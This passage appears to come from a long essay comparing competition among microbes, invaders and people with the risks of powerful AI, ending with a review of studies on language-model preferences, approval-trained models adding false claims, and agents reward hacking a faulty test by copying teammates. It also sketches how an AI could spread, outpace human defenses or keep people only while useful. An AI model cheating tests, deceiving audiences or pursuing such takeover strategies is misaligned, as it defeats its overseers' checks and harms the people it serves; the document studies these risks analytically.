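These by-products can limit the wasteful strain if they slow fermenting cells more than respiring ones. Fermenting cells then spread while the by-products are scarce and decline as the by-products build up, and the two types can reach a balance. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* predicts such coexistence only above a certain outflow rate. Below that rate, the efficient cells can displace the wasteful ones entirely. When researchers let yeast and *E. coli* evolve at slow outflow rates, the cells shifted to full respiration and got more growth from their food.

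Private food supplies also favor efficiency. Van Raay and colleagues (2021) took *E. coli* from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), where the bacteria had competed for shared glucose for up to 60,000 generations. They put the cells into tiny drops of growth medium surrounded by oil, so that outsiders could not take a group's food. The mutants that spread took up glucose more slowly but produced more offspring from it. These mutants compete poorly for shared food, so they could succeed only if the drops stayed separate.

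### Coexistence in Lenski's flasks

The biologist Richard Lenski started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) in 1988 with 12 nearly identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move about 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. They designed the conditions to be as simple as possible, with nothing meant to protect slow growers.

In one population, the bacteria split into two types that biologists call L and S, after their large and small colonies. The two types lived together for more than 30,000 generations, or about 12 years, even though L grows about 20 percent faster on glucose. If that were the only difference between them, the ratio of L to S would have more than doubled each day, and within about three weeks the daily transfer would probably have contained no S cells.

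*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) explains how L and S coexist. L grows fast on glucose by fermenting, which releases acetate. Both types can switch to eating acetate when the glucose runs out, but the faster a cell grows on glucose, the longer it takes to switch. S switches first and eats much of the acetate before L can start.

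The mixture corrects itself because L leaves more acetate when it is common, which helps S. When L is rare, there is less acetate and speed on glucose matters more. Mukherjee and colleagues started cultures with L and S cells in ratios of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10, and all of them settled into the same kind of stable mixture.

The researchers then added a large amount of acetate, the second food source, which had protected S only while L produced it. S no longer needed L to supply acetate, and L disappeared. When they replaced glucose with glycerol, the cells stopped releasing acetate, and L disappeared again because it grows more slowly than S on glycerol.

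Many of the other populations also split. *Evolution in an unchanging environment* (Markov, 2017) describes a study in which Benjamin Good, Lenski and their colleagues sequenced DNA from about 1,440 frozen samples covering 60,000 generations. In at least nine of the 12 populations, two groups of related bacteria had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, while useful mutations kept spreading within each group. A later reanalysis, *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*, argues that ordinary competition between mutants can hardly explain such long coexistence, and that interactions between the groups probably maintain it.

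Evolution can also create new kinds of food. After about 31,000 generations, one *E. coli* population in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) began to eat citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that the species normally can't use when oxygen is present. Turner and colleagues (2023) found that the citrate eaters released several other substances into the medium, and that both they and the cells that still couldn't eat citrate evolved to grow on these substances. The population had previously depended on one limiting food and now had at least five.

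If someone removes one of two coexisting types, the survivor may evolve a new type that fills the lost role. In 2024, Joao Ascensao and colleagues reported that when they isolated one type from two-type LTEE communities, it consistently split into two again. The new type grew somewhat like the missing one but differed from it in other ways. It descended from the survivor, so it replaced the lost type without restoring it. Similarly, a town that had lost its island to the machine would gain nothing if some of the machine's descendants later took up the town's old trade.

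Coexistence may take a long time to appear, and it may not last. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* describes several kinds of microbe that lived in well-mixed flasks for up to about 3,000 generations without splitting into coexisting groups. In the LTEE, such groups took about 16,000 generations to emerge on average, so the shorter experiment may have ended too soon. Wong and Good (2026) note that the balance between coexisting types can shift as their descendants acquire new mutations. In the L and S population, L seems to have gradually encroached on the foods that S used.

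### An advantage that shrinks as it spreads

A faster type may lose some of its advantage as it becomes common. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, measured this with mutations that had helped *E. coli* early in the LTEE. They mixed pairs of strains at four starting ratios. In about three quarters of the pairs, the mutant's advantage was smaller when it was common.

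Part of the reason is that the food runs out sooner when most of the population is the faster strain. Suppose a mutant grows at 1.0 per hour and its rival at 0.8, and there is enough food for the population to grow a hundredfold. While the mutant is rare, the food lasts about 5.8 hours, and the ratio of mutant to rival rises 3.2-fold. Once the mutant is common, the food lasts about 4.6 hours, and the ratio rises only 2.5-fold. The takeover slows down, but the mutant's share still rises every day.

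The rival survives only if the mutant's advantage becomes a disadvantage before the rival is gone. Ascensao and colleagues found this reversal in at least two pairs. Their analysis shows that running out of food sooner cannot cause it. In two other pairs, the advantage grew as the mutant spread.

In nature, viruses can keep a fast-growing microbe from displacing slower ones. As the fast grower becomes common, viruses that attack it find new hosts more easily, which can limit its numbers and leave food for slower microbes with better defenses.

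### One RNA that became a network

In Spiegelman's experiment, viral RNA lost its genes when researchers supplied the enzyme that copied it. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, began with an RNA that carried the gene for the main part of this enzyme. They supplied the machinery that reads genes and makes proteins, but copying could continue only if some RNA in each group kept a working version of that gene.

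They put the RNA into tiny droplets of water in oil and repeated these steps 240 times:

1. Keep the droplets warm for five hours while the RNA makes the enzyme and the enzyme copies the RNA.
2. Add four parts of fresh droplets, which contain no RNA, to one part of the old ones.
3. Stir hard, so that droplets merge, mix their contents and split again.

Copying errors soon produced parasites, short RNAs that had lost the gene but could still use an enzyme made by others. The host RNA was about 2,000 letters long, and the most common parasites in the later rounds were about 500. In a single well-mixed tube, parasites can take over and stop copying. Droplets limit the damage because parasites in one droplet cannot use the enzyme in another. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, which reports an earlier stage of the work, cites theory and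 experiments showing that such compartments let hosts survive.

For much of the experiment, different lineages rose and fell in turn. Over roughly the last 50 rounds, three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted fairly steadily. Mizuuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment twice from a population they had saved partway through, and both times the population diversified in a similar way but with different mutations.

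The final RNAs depended on one another. The enzyme from host 2 could copy all five. One parasite was a specialist that only host 2's enzyme copied well, while a general parasite could use the enzyme of any host. When the researchers put one RNA from each lineage into fresh droplets, host 3 disappeared, perhaps because it needed some other RNA that they had not isolated. The other four kept going for at least 22 rounds. Computer simulations predicted what would tend to happen without each of those four:

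| RNA removed | What tended to die out | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | The general parasite | The specialist used host 2 better |
| Host 2 | The specialist parasite | It had no enzyme to copy it |
| Specialist parasite | Host 1 | Host 2 was slightly faster and resisted the general parasite better |
| General parasite | Host 2, then the specialist | Only host 2 still had a parasite, so host 1 won |

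The third row shows how a parasite can protect a slower competitor. Host 2 would otherwise eliminate host 1, but the specialist parasite burdens host 2 and keeps the two hosts evenly matched. The researchers confirmed in the laboratory that the specialist disappears without host 2. They could not test the other three predictions, because the RNAs they left out soon reappeared.

This is the reverse of what happened to Spiegelman's RNA, although complexity increased in the population and not in any single molecule. The hosts kept their gene and gained mutations but no new genes, and the parasites became shorter, as Spiegelman's RNA had. Copying pressure removed the gene from RNAs that could get the enzyme elsewhere and preserved it in the RNAs that supplied the enzyme.

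### What protects the slower competitor

Each of these cases depends on a condition that could fail. The table gives an assessment of whether the same conditions would protect people from a powerful AI if nobody arranged them deliberately.

| Condition | Microbes it protected | Would it protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in space | Sensitive and poisonous *E. coli* on a still plate | Only if the AI could not cross the gap |
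| More than one limiting resource | S cells that ate acetate | Partly, and less as the AI became more capable |
| A rival whose advantage reverses as it spreads | Host 1 in the RNA network | Possibly, but the opposite could also happen |
| Dependence of the winner on the loser | RNA hosts with parasites in droplets | For as long as the AI needed people |
| Conditions that change before anyone wins | Plankton | Only if the AI won slowly and adapted poorly |

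Separation seems the least likely to hold. An AI that can act through a worldwide network is more like cells in a shaken flask than cells on a still plate. The distances between stars might protect a colony, but people live on the same planet as any AI they build.

Different needs would give people some protection. Machines need electricity, metals and cooling, while people need food, clean air and mild temperatures. The machine on the island might have no use for the town's fish. But a field that grows wheat can also hold solar panels, and an AI that could turn almost anything into energy or computers would compete with people for almost everything. L cells leave acetate for S because of limits in their chemistry, but an AI could avoid a similar trade-off by building a different machine for each resource.

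An AI might also face more obstacles as it spreads. Attackers have more reason to look for flaws in the most common system, much as viruses spread most easily through the most common microbe. This could stop one AI from taking over, but another AI with different flaws might benefit. People might also resist an AI more strongly as it gained influence. But each new data center could help the AI do research, defend itself and build the next one. Its advantage would then grow as it spread, and resistance would matter much more early on than later.

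Changing conditions help a slower competitor only if some of the changes favor it. A new season can make a fast-growing alga grow slowly because the alga cannot adapt in time. A capable AI, however, could adjust to many new conditions sooner than people could. If it could take over in a few months, conditions would also have little time to change.

While machines still need people to build chip factories, maintain power lines and make repairs, that dependence is people's strongest protection. It isn't enough on its own, since the cheating bacteria in the stirred chemostat depended on normal cells and still drove the population down. In the RNA experiment, droplets limited how far such damage could spread. Unlike the bacteria or the RNA, an AI could foresee the damage and spare the people it needed, but it could also foresee the value of replacing them. Until it replaced them, it would have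 a reason to keep its technicians alive and healthy, but not necessarily to leave power for other things people value, such as concert halls.

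## What extinctions caused by disease, invaders and people show

A parasite that kills its hosts destroys its own food supply. As hosts become scarce, the parasite should decline too, and the surviving hosts should recover, as they did in Ray's simulated computer. Among larger organisms, this protection sometimes fails. A microscopic fungus that kills frogs, for example, looks like a clear case of a simple optimizer destroying complex ones.

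### A fungus that kills frogs

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of frogs, toads and salamanders. Nearly all the damage comes from one fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which probably originated in Asia and spread around the world with human help. Biologists discovered it only in 1998, long after frogs had begun to disappear from apparently undisturbed forests.

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, about one in 15 of those known. They listed 90 of these as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild. Another 124 had lost more than 90 percent of their numbers.

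The fungus can do this because it infects many species, including some that carry it without dying, and also persists in the environment. It therefore doesn't depend on any single species, and can keep infecting a rare frog species until none are left.

Other biologists dispute the figure of 501. Lambert and Womack (2020) tried to rebuild the evidence ratings from the published data, and more than half of the species got a different rating. Many dropped from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. In *Response to Comment on Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss* (2020), Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues answered that their ratings also drew on 454 publications and on specialists' knowledge, which the data table didn't fully capture. They added that their critics' method cast doubt on some of the best-documented declines. Both sides agree that the fungus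 has done great harm. Panama Amphibian Rescue and Conservation Project's *Prior exposure to chytrid fungus does not protect harlequin toads* (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 200 species that have declined or disappeared.

The number of extinctions is uncertain too. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) lists only 37 documented amphibian extinctions from all causes, because the rules for declaring a species extinct are strict. Another 185 species may be extinct. A few of the missing species may still be found. *Simultaneous Detection of Missing Amphibians and Their Fungal Pathogen* reports DNA traces of a Brazilian frog missing for more than 40 years.

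Many frogs have also survived the fungus. At Boracéia, a research station in Brazil, frogs died off between 1979 and 1982, and scientists long disagreed about the cause. Penn State's *Ecological cold case* (2026) reports that researchers tested more than 370 museum specimens from 17 species. None of those collected before 1979 carried the fungus, but more than half of those from the 1980s did. When the researchers went back between 2022 and 2024, they found 12 of the 17 species. Most had apparently recovered, and the pattern of infection suggested that they had evolved to tolerate the fungus.

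Scheele and colleagues put a species' chance of recovering from a decline of more than 90 percent at less than one in ten. But they found few or no declines in Asia, Africa, Europe and North America, where the fungus is also widespread. Amphibians in some of these places may have evolved defenses over long exposure to it, though a lack of research or conditions unsuitable for the disease could also explain why so few declines were found.

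### A snake on Guam

The brown tree snake, which climbs trees and hunts at night, reached the Pacific island of Guam around 1950, probably among surplus war equipment from the New Guinea area. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, found that only three of Guam's 13 native forest birds survived there in the wild. They attributed nine of the ten losses to the snake, though one of the nine only tentatively. According to USDA APHIS's *NWRC Research Areas*, the same three birds survived in late 2025, but one, the Mariana crow, was close to extinction.

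The evidence that the snake caused the birds' decline is good, though nobody could run a controlled experiment on a whole island. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, showed that birds disappeared from areas as the snake spread into them. When she baited traps with birds, snakes took many of them in areas where wild birds had declined, but few or none where wild bird numbers were stable. Fritts and Rodda also considered wartime damage and heavy pesticide use as possible causes, but no species vanished from the forests when these were at their worst.

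An introduced shrew is a more likely cause than the brown tree snake for the loss of one of the species that disappeared from Guam, a ground-dwelling gecko. The gecko also disappeared from Saipan and Tinian, which had no brown tree snakes, but it survived on Rota. The shrew had reached Guam, Saipan and Tinian but not Rota.

As the native birds ran out, the snakes survived by eating other introduced animals, which had evolved alongside similar predators and kept up their numbers. This food supply let the snakes keep hunting the vulnerable native species until those species died out, just as hardier hosts had sustained the fungus while it wiped out vulnerable ones.

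The damage spread to species that the snake doesn't eat. Birds and fruit bats used to carry seeds around Guam's forests. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* reports that, for two common trees, less than 10 percent of seeds on Guam travelled away from the parent tree, compared with 60 percent or more on neighboring islands without the snake.

The snake was much better at catching Guam's birds than they were at escaping, but it isn't obviously simpler than a bird in body or behavior.

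### What people did to large mammals

Separating the effects of power from those of simple values requires a powerful agent with complex values, and people are the clearest example. About 50,000 years ago, 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighed more than a ton. Eleven are left, including elephants, rhinos and the hippopotamus. In a 2024 review, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues concluded that people were the main cause of the losses. Large mammals died out at different times on different continents, usually after people arrived, and earlier ice ages had brought similar swings in climate without comparable losses. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people, lost a smaller share of them than Australia or the Americas.

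Researchers still disagree about how much climate contributed. In 2021 Mathew Stewart and colleagues found that the decline of large animals in North America tracked changes in temperature better than changes in the human population. The human role is clearer in more recent cases. European explorers first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tons, in 1741, and hunters had wiped it out by about 1768. Fritts and Rodda report that Rota, the island nearest Guam, lost 13 of its 22 bird species at about the time people settled there.

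Hunters could have caused an extinction without intending or even noticing it. Suppose a population of 100,000 large animals would grow by 3 percent a year if left alone, and hunters kill 4 percent. The population then shrinks by 1 percent a year. Over a hunter's 30-year working life it falls by about a quarter, which the hunter might put down to bad luck. After a thousand years, about four animals are left.

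The hunters had complex values. People in Ice Age Europe made flutes, buried their dead and painted mammoths and woolly rhinos on cave walls, and both animals are now extinct. A stronger agent needs only one reason to take a resource, and having many other wants doesn't remove that reason. For these hunters, the reason may have been as simple as wanting food.

Farming is closer to the displacement in the island story. Luedtke and colleagues found that agriculture affects 77 percent of threatened amphibian species, more than any other threat they list. Farmers want the land and have nothing against the frogs, much as the machine needs the town's electricity.

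### What people protect on purpose

People also use their power to keep weaker species alive. Luedtke and colleagues credit conservation with improving the status of 63 amphibian species since 1980, nearly always by protecting or managing their habitat. In California's Sierra Nevada, researchers spent 15 years moving frogs from populations that had recovered from the fungus to places where the species had died out. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* found that these frogs could re-establish populations even with the fungus still present. The snake eliminated the Guam kingfisher from Guam, but the bird survived in captivity. It is now breeding in the wild again after nearly 40 years, on a different island, according to The Nature Conservancy's *The Sihek (Guam Kingfisher) Finds Hope on Palmyra Atoll*.

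Protecting one species often means destroying another. Over the past century, people have tried to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands, and 88 percent of the attempts succeeded. Whether a rat or a rare bird survives on such an island depends largely on which one people care about. In these cases people, who are strong and have complex values, deliberately displace a weaker species to benefit another.

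So far the protection has been much smaller than the damage. Since 1980, amphibian species have moved into a worse category of extinction risk 788 times, while only 120 species have moved into a better one. Almost half of those 120 improved without help.

People also decide how protected animals live. The southern corroboree frog of Australia survives mainly through captive breeding. Xinhua's *Genomic selection offers hope for endangered Australian frog* (2026) reports a plan to use genetic data to choose which frogs breed. This might increase the frogs' average survival time after exposure to the fungus by about 9 percent in one generation. Such a change is mild and helps the frogs, whereas Soares worried that an AI might keep people alive but alter them to suit itself.

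### How often newcomers do serious harm

The fungus and the snake are famous because of the damage they did, so a list of notorious invaders makes newcomers look more dangerous than they usually are. Estimating the risk requires also counting the newcomers that did little harm.

IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity research, has made the broadest count of introduced species and their effects. In its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) report that people have established more than 37,000 species outside their natural ranges. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of these, a little under a tenth. At least 218, or about one in 170, have wiped out a native species somewhere.

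Invaders played a part in 60 percent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only known cause of 16 percent. These figures look very different from the earlier ones, but both sets can be right because extinctions are rare and invaders are numerous. Invaders can contribute to most extinctions even if a given invader is unlikely to cause one.

The true proportion of harmful newcomers could be higher than a tenth, because nobody has studied the effects of every established species and some invaders do little for decades before they spread. It could also be lower, because the 37,000 leave out species that arrived and failed to establish themselves.

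The count also helps check whether simpler organisms make more destructive invaders. IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* gives the figures by type of organism, and the middle column below is calculated from its counts.

| Type of invader | Established species with documented harm | Share of all harmful invaders | Share of invaders that caused local extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
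| Plants | 6% | 30% | 15.4% |
| Invertebrates | 22% | 53% | 32.4% |
| Vertebrates | 14% | 13% | 50.9% |
| Microbes, including fungi | 11% | 4% | 1.2% |

The figures don't support the idea that simpler bodies make deadlier invaders. Vertebrates are only about an eighth of the harmful species but half of those that have wiped out a native species somewhere. Microbes are rare in the last column, but biologists probably miss many of them, as they missed the frog fungus for decades, and a single microbe can do enormous damage. Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026) describes another disease that has helped remove a species, a Hawaiian bird, from the wild.

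The same invader can also be ruinous in one place and not in another. In the Black Sea, a comb jelly, a soft-bodied sea animal, ate the tiny animals that anchovies feed on and helped cause the anchovies' collapse. It has also invaded the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, where no such collapse followed. Islands are especially vulnerable, accounting for 90 percent of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause.

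These figures show that newcomers usually don't displace the locals, but neither a tenth nor one in 170 is a good estimate of the danger from a powerful AI. Most introduced species are no stronger than the species they meet, and many struggle to survive at all. People are the only example of a newcomer that can outdo everyone at nearly everything, so the figures don't show what happens in such cases.

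### From organisms to agents with values

A fungus has no values. Saying that it "wants" to spread just means that fungi that spread well leave more descendants. It will grow on the last frog in a valley as readily as on the first, whereas an agent that cared about spreading might leave a few frogs alive to breed.

The frogs' deaths aren't a case of simple values defeating complex ones, even if natural selection is an optimizer with the number of copies as its measure, as supporters of the analogy could argue. Selection shaped both the fungus and the frog by that measure, so their values are equally simple if reproductive success counts as an organism's value. If it doesn't, the fungus has no values.

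The fungus has a simpler body than a frog, but that doesn't mean it has a simpler goal. Small organisms tend to reproduce quickly, which lets them spread and evolve faster than large ones, but this advantage comes from their size and short lives rather than from simpler goals.

The snake also couldn't agree to leave the flycatcher alone in exchange for something, and the flycatcher couldn't have enforced such an agreement. People and AI systems can foresee the results of their actions, bargain, and keep or break promises, so extinctions in nature are poor evidence that bargaining between agents would fail.

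Foresight could also make a strong agent more dangerous than any invader. The frogs at Boracéia had decades to evolve tolerance, and the fungus could not plan ahead to prevent it. An agent that saw people developing a defense could act to stop them before they finished.

In these cases, the worst losses often fell on species with no experience of the newcomer, such as birds that had never met a tree snake and large mammals that had never met people. This pattern doesn't depend on what the stronger side values. People have never lived beside agents far more capable than themselves, but unlike the birds, they can prepare a defense without waiting for generations of evolution.

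### Which version each case supports

Treating animals' wants as simpler than people's, as they seem to be, the cases fit the grid of power and complexity as follows.

| Case | Values of the stronger side | Values of the weaker side | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus and frogs | None | Simple, if any | The power version, as a loose parallel |
| Snake and Guam's birds | Simple | Simple | The power version |
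| People and large mammals | Complex | Simple | The power version, with the simpler side losing |
| People and species they protect | Complex | Simple | An exception to the power version |

The power version fits the cases well, but the last row shows that it describes a tendency rather than a law. A strong agent can spare a weak one if it cares enough, as people have spared some species while destroying others. The third row shows that a winner's values don't have to be simple. It doesn't show that complex values help, because people had far more power than the animals they hunted.

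None of these cases is a contest between equals, so none tests the simplicity version. The human record comes closest to testing the simplification version. People have competed with one another for some 2,000 generations since the first known flutes and cave paintings, and they still make music and art. This is weak evidence against simplification, because music may have helped its makers attract mates or hold groups together, in which case competition would not be expected to remove it.

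## Evidence from present AI systems on values and competition

Language models are systems that learn from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever a user writes. Researchers can ask these models what they prefer, and can make them compete and record how their behavior changes. The results bear on two parts of the claim, that powerful AI systems will have simple values and that competition makes values simpler.

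### Understanding values and being moved by them

In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a genie gets someone's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out. The wish specified only how far she should be from the building's center, not that she should be alive and unhurt. Stories like this suggested that stating human values fully enough for a machine would be a large part of making AI safe.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that the language model GPT-4 had made this part look easier. It usually did what users meant, even when their words were incomplete, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He distinguished three things an AI might have:

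1. an understanding of human values, which it might keep to itself or lie about
2. a usable judgment of how good any outcome is, which people can ask for and inspect
3. a motive to bring about the outcomes it judges to be good

Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to providing the second about as well as an ordinary person could, but he did not claim that it had the third.

Barnett was answering Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he paraphrased them, they had never doubted that an AI would understand human values, and the hard part was always making it care about them. Barnett agreed that they had always expected this difficulty, but he quoted their older writing to show that they had also expected trouble with the second item. In 2016, for instance, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would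 be no easy task".

We have good reason to expect AIs to learn to understand people more easily than they learn to care about them. An AI with false beliefs about people will do badly at many tasks, so training on any of those tasks tends to correct the beliefs. But caring less about people need not make an AI any worse at chemistry or economics, so developers have to reward caring separately. They can do that, and can penalize subtler mistakes as the AI improves. However, an AI that wanted something else and knew what its trainers were looking for could behave just as well as a caring one while they watched.

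Moral judgment that is good enough to consult may still be unsafe to maximize. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgment from an AI than people have, since Yudkowsky's story was about judgments that anyone would make. That seems right for an AI that checks ordinary plans against this judgment. But an AI that searched every possible outcome for the one the judgment rated highest would tend to find the rare cases where the judgment was badly wrong, as the theorems on proxies suggest.

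Barnett's argument weakens one advantage of simple values. If a goal can refer to judgments that a model already makes, a complex goal no longer needs a long description. Christiano's most important exception to the strategy-stealing assumption was a world where people can build smart AI but cannot give it their values. Soares has said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at any goal at all. If he is right, someone who wanted an AI to make only paperclips would face most of the same difficulty.

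### What models choose when they have to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as indifferent. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, a program chose the most informative pairs to ask about.

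The researchers then looked for scores that would predict the answers. Each outcome gets an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick x about 76 percent of the time. The better such scores fit a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

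Across 23 models, larger models had more coherent preferences. One test measured how often preferences formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent. The scores also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

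Coherent values can still be complex. Someone who can rank 500 novels without contradicting herself has coherent tastes, but stating them may take the whole list. A machine that valued only making copies would also have coherent preferences, but one line could state them. To tell simple values from complex ones, researchers have to check how well a short rule predicts a system's preference scores.

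Mazeika and colleagues tested AI models for an interest in power and reproduction. They rated outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated power gained by force from other kinds. More capable models tended to score power gained by force lower, although a few still favored it. The models' scores had a moderate positive correlation with other kinds of power, and this correlation showed no trend as models became more capable.

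To test whether models value reproduction, the researchers described futures in which AI systems multiplied, and varied how similar those systems were to the model being tested. They rated each future by multiplying this similarity by the reproductive benefit to those systems. The correlation between these ratings and the models' own scores was moderate, and above 50 percent for some models. An agent that wanted only to spread its own kind would have a correlation near 100 percent. A correlation of 50 percent accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a model's scores, so most of the variation came from something else. The researchers call this part of their study preliminary.

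Some of these preferences were not good. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. For quantities such as lives, the scores often rose with the logarithm of the number, so each doubling added the same amount. An agent with such preferences values each additional unit less than the last but always prefers more.

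Two other results matter for long competition. Larger models were less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. They also discounted delayed money hyperbolically, which leaves more weight on the distant future than the standard exponential pattern does. If an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter both value a reward a year away at half of an immediate one, the exponential discounter values a reward five years away at 3 percent of an immediate one, and the hyperbolic discounter values it at 17 percent. In Blume and Easley's markets, this kind of patience helped determine which traders survived.

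The method records a model's one-letter answers about imaginary outcomes, which have no consequences for the model. It does not establish whether the same preferences guide the model in a long task. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that any single scoring function could describe a language model, because its answers depend on the whole conversation and may imply inconsistent values when compared. The low rate of preference cycles is evidence against the strongest form of that objection, but the models answered those questions without any prior conversation. Later experiments with agents carrying out tasks have shown how much a few lines of context can change a model's behavior, which is a reason not to treat scores from isolated questions as fixed values.

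### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether success with an audience makes models less honest. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about news events. For each product, candidate or event, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model, explained what they thought of the messages and chose one.

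The simplest training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on new items and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the second method's results as percentages of messages.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
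|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| False campaign claims | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| False claims in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

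The percentage increases look large because the starting numbers were small. False claims in Qwen's posts rose by 189 percent, but more than 95 percent of its posts still contained none. The paper's best-known figures also pair results from different training runs. The 6.3 percent increase in sales and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing in its summary both come from Llama, but under different training methods. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

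The gains in popularity were modest. Under the second method, trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. El and Zou checked one case with real people, and the gain carried over. Volunteers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

If dishonesty had spread because it won contests, the models that gained the most should have become the most dishonest. They often did, but there were clear exceptions. Under the simpler method, Qwen misrepresented products 57 percent more often while its sales barely changed. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. Audience approval is a proxy that leaves out truth, so the training did nothing to preserve truth when the two conflicted, but it also didn't discourage truth when the audience didn't mind it.

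These results show that competition made the models follow some of their instructions less closely. They are weaker evidence that it simplified the models' values. El and Zou tested each model on the kind of task it was trained for, in which the goal was to win over an audience. Those tests can't distinguish a model that has come to care only about approval, which would also mislead people in unrelated work, from one that has merely learned what sells and would not.

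### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also affect one another without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

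In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. What it contained made a great difference.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

In the first round of one experiment, a third of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

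Of these experiments, this one comes closest to simplification. The agents started with a two-part goal, to pass the tests and obey the rule, and most dropped the second part once they saw that the system rewarded only the first. They understood the rule, but in their written reasoning they often cited the earlier acceptance as permission to break it. The result supports the reply to Barnett, since an AI can know what people want and still do something else.

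The cheating rate also depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised it from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see six neighbors' previous work, without labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When they posted warnings, the final share was 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. In a separate experiment, warnings were much less effective when the record marked a cheat as accepted by the system. After a warning, 82 percent of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the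 cheat had no label.

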